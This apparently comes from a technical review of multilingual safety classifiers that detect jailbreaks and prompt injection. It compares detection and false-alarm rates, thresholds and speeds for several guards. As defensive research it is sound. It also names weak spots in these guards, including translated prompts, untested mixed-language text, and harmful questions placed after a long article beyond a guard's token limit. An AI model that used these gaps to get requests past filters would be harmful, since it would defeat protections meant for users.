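The filter blocks the message if its closest match scores at or above a threshold. The table below shows the percentage of unsafe prompts the filter caught while flagging about 1% of safe ones, in English and after translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic.

| Test set | Content | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | Same collection as the stored examples | 25.6 | 20.1 to 22.8 |
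| safe-guard-prompt-injection | Familiar attack templates | 91.9 | 78.5 to 87.7 |
| JailbreakBench | Varied harmful requests | 23.0 | 14.0 to 21.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Varied unsafe content | 3.3 | 4.5 to 6.4 |

Translating the prompts lowered the score by at most 13 points, while changing the kind of prompt lowered it by up to 89. The method detects attacks that resemble known ones in any of the four languages, but it misses most other harmful requests, even in English.

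Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter cut successful attacks on the first test set by 96%, which is hard to reconcile with it catching a quarter of the attacks. In one of their results, five successful attacks made up 62.5% of the prompts that got past the filter, so only eight of about 500 prompts got past it. The threshold must have been much lower than the one used for the table. In another test on that collection, a low threshold caught 98% of English attacks but also flagged 80% of harmless English prompts.

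Storing more examples isn't enough by itself, because it increases false alarms as well as detection. The score is a maximum, so adding examples can raise the score of a harmless or harmful message but never lower it. Using all the examples instead of a quarter of them raised detection of Chinese attacks from 62% to 78% and false alarms from 22% to 38%.

The threshold the filter needs also depends on the language. Keeping false alarms near 1% on the first set required a threshold of 0.79 for English but 0.73 to 0.75 for the translations. A system could use a language identifier to choose the threshold, but it would also need a threshold for mixed text. Alanova and colleagues tested only prompts that were each written entirely in one language.

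### Two small classifiers for many languages

*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces another encoder, MLJailDe. Its training data started as only 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks. A language model translated them into ten languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili, and the researchers kept the translations that preserved the meaning and had the same effect on a model as the originals, giving 3,471 examples.

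Training then pulls prompts with the same label together, whatever their language, and pushes prompts with different labels apart. Suppose a Tamil jailbreak has a similarity of 0.6 to a Swahili jailbreak and 0.8 to a harmless Tamil prompt. With the paper's settings, the Swahili jailbreak gets only 12% of the weight in this comparison. Training raises that share so that the label matters more than the language.

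MLJailDe's headline F1 of 98.5% is the best of five runs, which averaged 97.3%. Training on English alone gave 19.1%, and adding plain translations raised this to 96.7%. Filtering the translations improved F1 by no more than the difference between runs. When the researchers left one language out of training, F1 on that language averaged 97.1%, with a low of 87.7% for Burmese. Each language had only 60 test prompts. All of them were whole translations, so MLJailDe has no result for mixed text.

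Bansal and Mishra (2025) wanted their classifier, CREST, to cover 100 languages without collecting training data in each. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing encoder represents them, and picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group. They then trained CREST on 30,000 prompts translated into these 13 languages.

Training a model on one language seems to help it classify text in a related one. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Hindi had an F1 score of 86.1 on Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for a model trained directly on Sindhi.

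To test mixed text, Bansal and Mishra used the queries by Yoo and colleagues that combine up to ten languages. The smaller version of CREST, with 279 million parameters, scored 93.2 on these queries and 93.4 on their source, MultiJail, where each prompt is in one language. Mixing therefore made almost no difference, although the guard probably missed about 13% of the harmful prompts in both tests.

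These queries are all harmful, so they can't measure false alarms. JailbreakBench gives some evidence about them because it has 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Flagging all 200 would give an F1 of 66.7. In English, the smaller CREST scored 70.4 and the larger version scored 78.2. If the smaller version caught 80 of the harmful prompts, it must also have flagged about 47 of the harmless ones.

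### Data, speed, coverage and false alarms

The miss rates in this table come from different test sets, so they don't show which guard is best.

| Guard | Training data | Size or speed | Languages | Harmful mixed prompts missed | Harmless mixed prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 30,000 English prompts and about 6,000 in other languages, with explanations | 8 billion parameters | 5 in training, 12 in tests | 6% to 16% | Not reported |
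| Bangla classifier | 7,172 prompts in three forms | 237 million parameters | Bangla, with English, Hindi or Urdu words | 1% | About 2%, or 14% without the complaints |
| English example matching | None, but 13,811 stored prompts | One embedding and a search | 4 in tests | Not tested | Not tested |
| MLJailDe | 540 English prompts and their translations | 38 prompts per second | 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
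| CREST | 30,000 prompts in 13 languages | 279 or 560 million parameters | 100 | About 13% | Not reported |

Size is only a rough guide to speed. When Oblakov and colleagues timed 15 guards in one run, their own model with 0.6 billion parameters took 14 milliseconds per message and Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, took 63. But a version of PolyGuard with 0.5 billion parameters took 77 milliseconds. Speeds differ partly because some guards generate more text than others. MrGuard generates an explanation before each verdict, so it should be considerably slower than Llama Guard 3, which is about the same size. The encoders generate no text and should be among the fastest.

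For a service whose users mostly share one or two languages, the Bangla method is the most promising. It needs a small encoder and a few thousand labelled prompts that cover every written form the users write in. The developer should add harmless questions on sensitive subjects and some mixed-language messages that people actually wrote. For a service with dozens of languages, CREST's approach is more practical, if its false alarms prove acceptable.

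False alarms can easily outnumber the extra attacks caught. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 messages a day, 4,995 ordinary messages and 20 harmful ones mix languages. A false positive rate of 2.4% on mixed messages would cause about 120 wrong refusals a day, and a rate of 14% would cause about 700. The higher rate comes from prompts chosen partly for being ambiguous, so the rate on everyday messages should be lower, but only a test on real messages can show by how much.

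### When a switch detector still helps

Translating and re-checking every flagged message is much less useful when the guard already reads mixed text well. In the same example, the detector flagged about 20 harmful messages and 6,400 ordinary ones a day. If the guard missed 6.4% of harmful mixed prompts, as MrGuard did on MultiJail, only about one of the 20 would get past it. A second check that caught half of those misses would stop roughly one more harmful message every two days, but it would wrongly refuse 128 ordinary ones each day. That is about 200 wrong refusals for each additional harmful message stopped, compared with 32 for the weaker guard in the original example.

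The detector may be more useful for correcting the guard's false alarms. When the guard blocks a message that mixes languages, the system could have a larger guard judge both the original and a translation before refusing. The larger guard would then review hundreds of messages a day instead of thousands. The Tamil-English test suggests this could work, since sending disagreements between two versions to a reviewer cut wrong flags by more than half. The larger guard would also release some harmful messages by mistake, so the defender has to measure those as well as the false alarms it corrects.

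Language identification is also still needed for forms of text that the guard hasn't learned, such as romanized text if a Bangla classifier was trained without it, and for languages that a commercial guard handles badly.

A long message may also exceed a guard's input limit. The Bangla classifier reads at most 256 tokens and MLJailDe at most 512, although the prompts in MLJailDe's speed test averaged 1,526. If somebody pastes in a long English article and adds a question in Bangla at the end, a guard with such a limit may never process the question. The basic remedy is to split the message into shorter pieces. A detector that labels each paragraph can then help pick out the question, so the guard can judge it both separately and together with the article.
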